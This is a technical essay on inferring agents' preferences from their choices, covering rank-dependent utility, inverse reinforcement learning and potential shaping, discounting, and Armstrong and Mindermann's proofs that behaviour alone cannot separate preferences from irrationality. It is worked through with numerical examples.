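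Polisson and colleagues measured how often such sets yield a prediction. In the experiment they used, 207 people divided budgets and then each made nine choices between a sure sum and a fifty-fifty gamble. Rank-dependent utility with any increasing u predicted only 78 of the 1,863 choices. Requiring u to be concave raised this to 949. A standard one-parameter formula for u predicted every choice, but only 56 per cent of those predictions were correct, compared with 62 per cent of the original 78. The experimenters had designed the gambles to make two ways of fitting the formula disagree, so these accuracy rates aren't typical. In a check on the Berkeley data that compared a purchase with a random cheaper bundle, the weaker assumptions settled 50 of 60 cases.

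Sometimes the observer must choose for the agent before the set of possible utility functions is small enough. Minimax regret is one rule for doing so. An option's regret under a given utility function is the expected utility lost by picking it instead of the best available option. The observer picks the option whose largest regret over the set is smallest.

Suppose the options are a sure $50 and a 61 per cent chance of $100. The sure $50 does worst if v = 0.6, with a regret of 0.61 − 0.6 = 0.01. The gamble does worst if v = 0.625, with a regret of 0.625 − 0.61 = 0.015. So the observer picks the sure $50. If they can randomise, they can reduce the largest regret to 0.006 by giving the agent the sure $50 with probability 0.6 and the gamble otherwise. The rule depends on how the observer scales the functions. Setting $0 to 0 and $100 to 1 treats the gap between those prizes as equally important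 under every function, and the observer can't confirm that from the agent's choices.

With rank-dependent utility and an unknown w, the same rule favors neither option. If v is close to 0 and w jumps from a low value at 0.6 to nearly 1 at 0.61, the regret of the sure $50 is almost 1. If v is close to 1 and w(0.61) is close to 0, the regret of the gamble is almost 1. Both cases fit the agent's two answers. Measuring w would allow the observer to choose. If w(0.25) = 0.3, w(0.4) = 0.4, w(0.6) = 0.5 and w(0.61) = 0.505, then v is between 0.5 and 0.75. The largest regret is 0.005 for the sure $50 and 0.245 for the gamble, so the observer can pick the sure $50 even though the range for v is ten times as wide as under expected utility.

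## What sequential behaviour reveals about a reward function

An agent often chooses an action mainly for what it leads to. A driver may sit through ten minutes of traffic to reach a fast road, and an observer who looked at that choice alone would conclude that the driver likes traffic. To infer preferences from behaviour over time, the observer has to distinguish an action's immediate reward from what the action makes possible later.

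Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the standard attempt to do this. It describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set of states, such as the places where a driver can be;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state;
- a reward function r, which gives a number r(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′;
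- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The agent's return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function from the policy, usually when the observer knows everything else about the environment.

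This framework assumes the independence axiom. A policy is effectively a lottery over paths through the environment, and the agent ranks these lotteries by expected return, so the return acts as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. If a fair coin flip at the start decides between two policies, the expected return is the average of theirs. The framework also assumes that the utility of a path is a discounted sum of separate rewards, which expected utility theory does not require. Researchers have mostly relaxed other assumptions: that the agent never errs, that it discounts at a constant rate, or that its beliefs are correct.

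### Three behavioural models

Consider a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and go. Going takes the agent to the other state. The agent earns 1 each time it stays in B and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Staying in B for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From A, the best plan is to go to B and stay there, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In state A, Q is 9 for going and 8.1 for staying. In state B, Q is 10 for staying and 8.1 for going. The three standard behavioural models map these values to behaviour in different ways.

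An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest Q. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action some of the time, with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. A maximum causal entropy agent maximises its expected return plus α times the entropy of its choice at each step. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is, from zero when one action is certain to its highest value when all actions are equally likely. This agent's action probabilities are also exponential, but in a "soft" Q that includes future entropy bonuses.

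| Behavioural model | Goes when in A | Stays when in B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 71% | 87% |
| Maximum causal entropy, α = 1 | 67% | 84% |

The Boltzmann-rational agent plans as though it will act perfectly from the next step on, whereas the maximum causal entropy agent allows for its own future randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate the second kind of planning with a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would make that route slower.

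An observer learns the least from optimal behaviour, because it reveals which action is best but not by how much. In the two-state world, adding a penalty of 1 for staying in A leaves the optimal policy unchanged but alters how the agent compares other policies. Staying in A for ever is exactly as good as shuttling between the states before the penalty is added, and worse afterwards. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity exists in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions. If the agent may break ties however it likes, the observer can't even rule out a reward of zero everywhere, since that reward makes every action optimal.

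Mistakes help the observer because their frequency depends on how much the actions differ in value. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 stays in B 87 per cent of the time, then its Q-value for staying must exceed its Q-value for going by log(0.87/0.13), or about 1.9. Skalse and Abate prove that under both noisy models, ideal data are enough to infer how the agent ranks all the policies available in that environment. The observer still has to choose a unit, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged.

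### Potential shaping

The observer can know the value of every policy and still not know which steps earn the reward. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward function:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Along any path, the agent gains a state's discounted potential when it arrives and loses the same amount at the next step. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every path from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

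In the two-state world, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |

Under the original reward, the agent seems to enjoy being in B. Under the shaped one, it seems mostly to enjoy the trip to B and to hate the trip back. But all three kinds of agent behave exactly as before, because shaping doesn't change the difference in value between the two actions in either state. In A, going is still worth 9 and staying 8.1. In B, both values fall by the same amount, to 5 for staying and 3.1 for going.

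For a maximum causal entropy agent, shaping is also the only ambiguity, provided that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this theorem to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of economic choice, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it in 2021 for inverse reinforcement learning. The proof is short. Set α to 1 and write V(s) for the agent's value of being in state s, entropy bonuses included. The probability π(a|s) of each action then satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), with the soft Q. Since Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

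r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states. The observer knows π but not V. Any two reward functions that produce the same π can therefore differ only through V, and that difference has the form of potential shaping.

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward function log π(a|s), which needs no calculation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this "trivial estimator" fits the observed behaviour perfectly. It does so for any policy that takes every action with nonzero probability. So without further restrictions on the reward, no such policy observed in a single environment can refute the model, even if the agent violates independence.

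The trivial reward is still useful because it gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Under the original reward, an agent in A gets 9 by moving to B for good and 0 by staying in A forever. Under the trivial reward, which is the logarithm of the maximum causal entropy agent's probabilities, the returns are −1.9 and −10.9, also 9 apart. So the observer can tell how much better one policy is than another, in units that depend on α, without knowing where the reward comes from.

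### When the environment changes

Suppose the passage from A to B breaks, so that an agent that chooses "go" in A remains in A. An agent in B can still walk to A. With the original reward, it stays in B and gets 10, because if it left, it would be stuck in A with nothing.

Suppose an engineer infers the shaped reward and uses it to train a new agent, giving it a reward of 4.5 whenever it chooses "go" in A. In A, the agent can collect 4.5 at every step, for a return of 45. From B, staying gives 0.5/0.1 = 5, and leaving gives −5 + 0.9 × 45 = 35.5. The agent therefore leaves B and tries the broken passage forever.

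The problem is that the payment depends on the action instead of the state the agent reaches. If the engineer applied the shaping formula to the new transition, from A back to A, the payment would be 0 and the agent would stay in B. But while the passage worked, "go" never ended in A, so the agent's behaviour contained no information about what that transition was worth. Skalse and Abate show that behaviour doesn't settle this under any of the three standard models. For each state and action, the observer can divide the reward among the possible next states in any way that preserves its average, and can give impossible transitions any reward.

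Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition function in the new environment differs from the old one in even one state, the identified set contains reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment, whatever the agent's true reward is.

A change in the discount factor has the same effect in almost any environment. If Φ(A) = 1,000 and Φ(B) = 0 in the original two-state world, the shaped reward is −100 for staying in A, −1,000 for going to B, 1 for staying in B and 900 for going to A. With γ = 0.9, the agent still goes to B and stays. With γ = 0.89, the potentials no longer cancel, which leaves an extra reward of 10 for each step that ends in A. From B, staying is now worth 9.1, while moving to A and staying there is worth 90.9.

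These theorems describe which reward functions the identified set contains, not which one a particular algorithm selects. An algorithm that favours small rewards, for example, would avoid potentials in the thousands. But the problem does arise in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, a reward signal that depended on the original dynamics failed completely, while one learned by a method designed to separate the reward from the potential let the robot develop a crawling gait.

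The observer can make some predictions about new circumstances without knowing the exact reward. If someone forbids an action but the others still have the same effects, the potentials cancel as before, and reward functions that differ only by shaping all give the same prediction.

### Ways to pin down the potential

Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. In John Rust's model of when a bus company replaces its engines, for example, the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Suppose an observer of the maximum causal entropy agent assumes that going earns nothing in either state. For that action, the equation for r becomes

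V(s) = −log π(go|s) + 0.9V(s′).

The agent goes with probability 0.665 in A and 0.156 in B, so V(A) = 0.408 + 0.9V(B) and V(B) = 1.856 + 0.9V(A). The solution is V(A) = 10.94 and V(B) = 11.70. Substituting these values into the equation for staying gives a reward of log 0.335 + 0.1 × 10.94 = 0 in A and log 0.844 + 0.1 × 11.70 = 1 in B, so the observer has recovered the original reward exactly.

Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward function satisfies it whatever the agent does. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both can be right, because the effect of the assumption depends on what the inferred rewards are used for. If the agent's real rewards for going were 4.5 and −5, its behaviour would be the same, and the observer would still infer 0 and 1. The inferred rewards would predict the agent's behaviour correctly while the passage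 worked, but incorrectly once it broke. The assumption is easier to defend when one option naturally has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, in which a reader can always stop, earn nothing more from the story and never face the choice again.

Watching the agent in a second environment can replace the assumption with evidence. When the passage is broken, both actions in A lead back to A, so any difference in how often the agent takes them must come from the immediate reward. A maximum causal entropy agent chooses each action half the time under the original reward, but chooses "go" 99 per cent of the time under the shaped reward if the 4.5 belongs to the action. Behaviour in the two environments together rules out all potentials except those that are equal in A and B, which add the same constant to every reward. Cao and colleagues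 proved more generally that if the reward depends only on state and action, behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition functions identifies it up to a constant.

A second agent can serve the same purpose if the observer knows that both agents have the same reward function. If the second agent discounts at 0.8 instead of 0.9, a potential that cancels for one agent doesn't cancel for the other. In the two-state world, their combined behaviour again fixes the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards. They also cite Rolland and colleagues, who proved in 2022 that observers can sometimes use behaviour in several environments to predict behaviour in a new one without fully identifying the reward.

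Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that let the robot crawl, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learning agent, and computes the classifier's score from a reward and a potential. Kang shows that the method is guaranteed to separate the reward from the potential only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. The two-state example violates the first of these conditions, since the agent earns 1 for staying in B but nothing for leaving it.

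If the reward may also change over time, the observer can choose a different potential at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, address this with an efficient, exact algorithm for finding the reward function that changes least often. This picks a simple explanation out of the identified set, but the same data would still fit an agent whose tastes change often.

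### Private reasons and private beliefs

Economists reached the same mathematics from a different explanation of why behaviour looks random. In dynamic discrete choice models, which Rust helped develop in the 1980s, the agent always takes the best action, but its reward for each action includes a shock that the observer can't see, such as a mood or a piece of local knowledge. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the agent's choice probabilities are exactly those of a maximum causal entropy agent.

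The two explanations differ on whether the agent satisfies the independence axiom. An agent that values entropy for its own sake violates betweenness, because it strictly prefers to randomise between two equally good actions. An agent with private shocks satisfies every axiom of expected utility. No amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the two agents. The difference matters to someone acting on the agent's behalf, who should randomise for the first kind of agent and find out about the shocks for the second.

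Rawat and Rust also compare why the two fields estimate reward functions. Machine-learning researchers mostly want to train agents that behave well. Their largest published application used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate drivers' preferences between routes, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists more often want to predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried. Gillingham and colleagues, for instance, inferred Danish consumers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then calculated what people would do under lower taxes. Choosing the wrong reward function from the identified set can cause large errors in such predictions.

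Not knowing the agent's beliefs makes the problem even harder. An agent that never leaves A may like it there, or may wrongly believe that the passage is blocked. In the two-state world, a policy is two numbers, the probabilities of going from A and from B. An observer who knows neither the agent's preferences nor its beliefs has nine unknowns: four rewards, a discount factor, and the agent's four estimates of the chance of ending up in B, one for each action in each state.

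Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs from the data and solve for the rewards. Sometimes it is more reasonable to assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. In a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and inferred what the players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They still needed some assumptions about the form of those beliefs.

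### Errors in the behavioural model

Suppose now that the observer's model of the agent is wrong. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates.

If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, they will find the correct optimal policies whenever the agent takes every action with positive probability and its best actions most often. They will rank all policies correctly only if the agent really is Boltzmann-rational, though they can be wrong about β. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the observer can similarly be wrong about α, but about nothing else if they want the full ranking. Under the optimality model, they can't be wrong about anything.

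The maximum causal entropy agent in the two-state world shows the difference. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and that moving between states earns nothing, will infer a reward of 0.89 for staying in B and 0.11 for staying in A. Under these inferred rewards, the optimal policy is still to go to B and stay there. But the observer thinks the agent would rather stay in A forever than keep moving between the two states, when neither earns it anything.

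Errors about the discount factor or the transition function do much more damage. If shaping doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, an arbitrarily small mistake about γ can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose two agents have a discount factor of 0.9, and the second agent's reward is the first's shaped with a potential of 1,000. The agents behave identically, so an observer who believes that both discount at 0.89 draws the same conclusion about both. But at 0.89 the two rewards make opposite behaviour optimal, so the conclusion must be badly wrong about at least one agent. Skalse and Abate find this surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

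They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This result is less worrying because it depends on agents that are almost indifferent between everything. An agent with tiny rewards for staying in B and another with equally tiny penalties both choose almost at random, so a slight error in the measured frequencies can make an observer mistake one for the other. This argument doesn't apply if the observer can rule out near-indifference. All of these results describe worst cases, and the size of a typical error would have to be estimated by simulation.

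More data reduces only some of these errors. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Quadrupling the demonstrations therefore roughly halves the error. The result holds even when the model is wrong, but the weights then converge to those that fit best, which need not be the agent's own. The error measure excludes differences in the weights that don't affect behaviour, so the result doesn't contradict the theorems on shaping.

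### Agents that change their minds

People often discount future rewards in a way that no standard model allows. Under exponential discounting, a reward t steps away gets the weight γᵗ. Under hyperbolic discounting, it gets 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, which falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Many experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the story. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

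−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

An agent can act on such preferences in three natural ways. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent makes the best plan at each moment without foreseeing that it will abandon that plan, so it buys the membership but then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys the membership. All three have the same reward function and discounting.

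An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal and discounts exponentially would badly misread the naive agent, which pays for a membership and then doesn't use it. If going home is worth 0 with or without a membership, the observer has to conclude that the agent doesn't mind buying one, or even enjoys it.

Even an observer who knows the correct model of discounting can't fully determine the reward function. For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour fixes the reward up to a modified kind of potential shaping. This has no simple formula, but the observer can compute it by working backwards from the final step. The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the same agent in the same environment, but it matters if the observer wants to know what would be best for the agent without the reversals. In almost any environment that is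 sure to end, some other reward function explains the behaviour equally well but leads to a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. Exceptions arise only when γ equals the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one, and even then the problem remains in some environments.

This limits how well a machine could watch impatient people, infer what they really want, and pursue it patiently. The gym-goer's choices don't contain enough information for that, even if the observer knows exactly how the gym-goer discounts and plans. An observer who doesn't know how the agent plans can infer even less.

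### Agents that care about risk

Standard models also assume that the agent is neutral towards risk in its return. The agent can still be averse to risk in money, because a reward isn't a sum of money. Suppose an agent faces a series of gambles, doesn't discount, and wants to maximise the expected square root of its total winnings. With nothing so far, it prefers a sure $36 to an even chance of $121, since 6 is more than 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. With $100 already, it prefers the gamble, since 12.4 is more than √136, or about 11.7. No reward that depends only on the amount won in each gamble explains both choices. But if the observer includes the agent's winnings in the state and defines the reward as the increase in the square root of the total, the rewards add up to the agent's utility, apart from a constant.

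That method works because the agent still maximises expected utility, so it fails for an agent that violates independence. Marianne's two indifferences from earlier imply utilities of 0.7 and 0.5 for pineapple. If both arise in one environment and the reward depends only on the food she ends up with, no reward function fits both. The observer could fit both by letting the reward depend on the action too and giving each gamble its own number, but couldn't use those numbers to predict her choices about gambles she hasn't yet faced.

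Some researchers have instead tried to build attitudes to risk into the behavioural model. The longer of Skalse and Abate's two papers cites a 2018 analysis by Singh and colleagues of inverse reinforcement learning for agents with different forms of risk-sensitivity. Skalse and Abate's study of discounting lists prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and judge outcomes as gains or losses, among the models whose identified sets have not yet been worked out.

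## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality

Every observer so far has assumed a model of the agent's behaviour, such as that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards, distorts probabilities or plans naively. An observer who doesn't know which model is true has to infer both the agent's mistakes and its preferences from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough to determine both. They also argued that it doesn't help to favour simple explanations, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data.

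Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into two parts. The reward function R is what the agent wants. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. To exclude sampling error, they assume that the observer knows π perfectly and so can predict everything the agent will do.

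### Five explanations of one gym-goer

The naive agent in the earlier gym example bought a membership and then went home. At least five pairs produce this behaviour, of which the first is the true one:

| Planner | Reward function | Best plan under that reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: plans to exercise, then changes its mind | −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits | Buy and exercise |
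| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for buying, 1 for going home as a member, 0 otherwise | Buy and go home |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for buying, −1 for going home as a member, 0 otherwise | Go home without buying |
| Indifferent: buys and goes home whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Any plan |
| Reversed naive: does what the naive planner would do if every reward changed sign | 1 for buying, 16 for exercising, −30 for the benefits | Buy and go home |

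Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. The greedy agent likes whatever it does and never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy agent hates whatever it does and gets everything wrong. The indifferent agent wants nothing. An observer can build all three for any policy, knowing only what the agent does.

An assistant's choice of pair affects whether it helps. Without discounting, the gym-goer's actual rewards total 13 for exercising, 0 for going straight home and −1 for buying a membership and not using it. An assistant that adopted the greedy pair would help the gym-goer buy memberships and waste them, the worst of the three plans.

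### No free lunch

The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. So if the observer assumes nothing about the planner, the identified set contains every reward function. This ambiguity is far worse than the ambiguity when the agent's rationality is known. For noisy agents of known rationality, the ambiguity did not change the ranking of policies in the original environment.

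The observer can't act safely in spite of this, either. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues studied agents that receive a corrupted reward signal, and proved that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret (its shortfall from the best policy) is at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to unknown planners. (One reviewer, in the NIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), thought this step took little work.)

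The half comes from comparing R, the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, with −R. A policy's regret is its distance from the top of that range under R, and its distance from the bottom under −R, because the order reverses. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more. For the gym-goer, the range runs from −1 to 13. Going straight home has a regret of 13 under the actual rewards and 1 under the reversed ones. An assistant that flips a coin between exercise and a wasted membership has an expected regret of 7 either way, and no plan has a better worst case.

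Observing the agent in more environments doesn't separate its preferences from its irrationality. In the previous section, watching the agent after the passage broke revealed which steps earned the reward, but only because the observer knew how the agent planned. Suppose the observer also watches the gym-goer when membership is free, when the gym is next door and when it closes at noon. These situations can be combined into one large environment whose first event determines what the gym is like. The gym-goer's behaviour there is still a single policy, and the observer can build the same degenerate pairs from it. An observer who could put a person into any simulated world, as *What is ambitious value learning?* allowed, would have the same problem with a longer policy.

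### Occam's razor

Armstrong and Mindermann claim that favouring simple hypotheses does not solve the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. This is more surprising than their no-free-lunch result, because such theorems are common in machine learning and favouring simplicity is the usual way around them. It usually works because a hypothesis that merely lists the data is normally much longer than one that explains them.

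The proof measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy. A few further instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, these instructions define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The reversed pair is only slightly more complex than the original, because it just adds two minus signs.

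The 100-bit figure depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" means the pair that correctly describes a particular person, and every other pair takes millions of symbols. The theorem therefore covers only languages in which the basic operations are short.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then combine them by modelling the agent as indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

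Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair also requires the intended pair, the one people would consider a reasonable description of the agent, to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this but don't prove it. Their main argument is that the intended pair contains a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to get all such effects right, because it determines how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. Under a degenerate pair, that shortfall is trivial to compute. For example, it is always zero for the greedy agent.

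They add that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and people, and within one person over time, so the intended pair must also contain arbitrary choices about whose judgement to follow. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of extracting preferences from behaviour without finding one.

### Could the intended pair be the simplest?

A critic can accept every proof and still reject the conclusion. The intended pair may well be complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the pair may be the shortest program that generates it. People may act as they do because they pursue certain goals with certain limitations, and there may be no shorter way to generate their behaviour. In that case, every degenerate pair contains the intended pair. Writing down the indifferent planner, for example, would require writing down the intended planner and reward function,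 computing the policy from them, and then discarding the reward function. A search that tried programs in order of length would therefore reach the intended pair first.

A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every additional bit, so a pair that is 100 bits longer is about 10³⁰ times less likely, even if it is almost as simple.

The critic can also point to physics, which explains events by initial conditions and laws. One could instead posit an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that ever happens, or initial conditions that list everything and laws that do nothing. By the same construction, both theories are almost as simple as the simplest one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

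Armstrong answers the analogy by saying that physicists want to predict events, including events under conditions that never arose. An observer can predict a person's behaviour in the same way, by learning the policy. Splitting the policy into preferences and mistakes is a further step, with no counterpart in prediction. This seems right, particularly about the reversed pair. A needless double negation in a physical theory doesn't matter to a physicist, because the predictions stay the same. But if an observer passes the reversed reward function on to a machine, the machine will maximise that function without the planner that cancelled the minus sign.

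Armstrong compares the complexity of the two kinds of pair to the size of compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, which represents the person's behaviour. The other unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one, which represents the full account of their biases. If both files are as small as possible, the file with two pictures must be larger, unless the second picture can be derived simply from the first. Armstrong grants that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the behaviour, but takes the failure to find one as evidence that there isn't.

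That evidence is weaker than it looks. A program that tries all programs of a given length until one reproduces the policy would be only a few lines long, and it would find the critic's shortest program, but no computer could finish running it. So an account of a person's biases could have low Kolmogorov complexity given their behaviour, even if no one could compute it in practice. The NIPS reviewer who complained about the no-free-lunch theorem also thought that an early draft didn't justify assuming that the intended pair is complex even given the policy. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation convincing, but the published paper still only argues for this assumption and doesn't prove it.

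However, one problem with the critic's hypothesis is that a brain need not contain a separate planner and reward function. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour has dozens of parts, someone must still decide which count as goals and which as limitations.

### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that an observer can't deduce from behaviour alone.

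Their poker example shows how much such an assumption can help in identifying preferences. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding of Bob's can beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to assume that a variable called "Bob's behaviour" actually represents his behaviour, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

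De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a much broader constraint, which is that people's values are rationally connected. Most people have never shown by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, yet anyone can infer it from their wish to stay healthy. In general, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

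V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. The impact of the vaccine is −10 − (−30) = 20. If she dislikes injections enough to give the vaccine an intrinsic value of −5, its total value to her is 15.

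De Font-Reaulx aims to predict how people value things they have never had to choose between, and the formula is well suited to that. It also counts against the greedy pair, which would treat Miriam's vaccination as something she simply enjoys, without linking it to the flu. But it doesn't exclude the reversed pair. The formula still holds if every value in it changes sign, so an agent with the opposite values and a planner that always picks the worst option would fit it equally well. The formula is also linear in probabilities, as expected utility is, so if Miriam distorts probabilities, it will give the wrong value for what the vaccine is worth to her. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

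### What independence rules out

Independence and its weaker forms can also serve as normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann don't ask which pairs such an axiom would exclude, so we have to infer the answer from their definitions.

Suppose the planner takes a utility function and returns a ranking of lotteries. An axiom about the agent's actual ranking excludes no compatible pair of planner and utility function, because all such pairs produce that ranking. The axiom can exclude pairs only if it applies to the planner, so that the ranking must satisfy independence, or whatever weaker axiom the observer prefers, for every utility function the planner might receive. Suppose Marianne satisfies independence in full and is indifferent between a pineapple and a lottery that gives her bread with 70 per cent probability and an apple otherwise.

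- The greedy and anti-greedy planners are out. They respond to rewards for the act of choosing, and some such rewards would make them violate any of these axioms.
- The indifferent planner survives. It returns Marianne's actual ranking every time, and that ranking satisfies the axiom.
- The reversed pair survives. In it, an apple is worth 1, a pineapple 0.3 and bread 0, and the planner minimises expected utility.
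- A planner that maximises the expected square root of utility also survives. It fits Marianne's choices if a pineapple is worth 0.49.

Even the exclusion in the first line is easy to get around. It does not rule out a planner that is greedy whenever the result satisfies the axiom and otherwise returns some fixed ranking that satisfies it.

A more useful assumption is that, when Marianne chooses between two sure outcomes, she takes the one with the higher utility. This rules out the indifferent planner and the reversed pair, but not the square-root planner or similar planners that use other powers, so pineapple could still have any utility between 0 and 1. The representation theorems give 0.7 because they define utility as the function whose expected value the agent maximises, which makes Marianne's attitude to risk part of what she wants. An observer who considered that attitude a mistake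 would need a different utility for pineapple, and her choices couldn't prove the observer wrong.

Partial independence allows all these planners and others too, such as one that distorts probabilities. If Marianne's choices follow the rank-dependent formula with a curved weighting function w, ideal data determine both u and w, as earlier theorems showed, but not whether w belongs to her preferences or to her mistakes.

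### Choices that never conflict

Economists have had the same argument in other terms. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the decomposition and keep only the comparisons on which a person's choices never conflict. They write x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any circumstances. The circumstances include "ancillary conditions", such as the time of the choice or the order of the options, which can affect the choice but which the observer considers irrelevant to the person's welfare.

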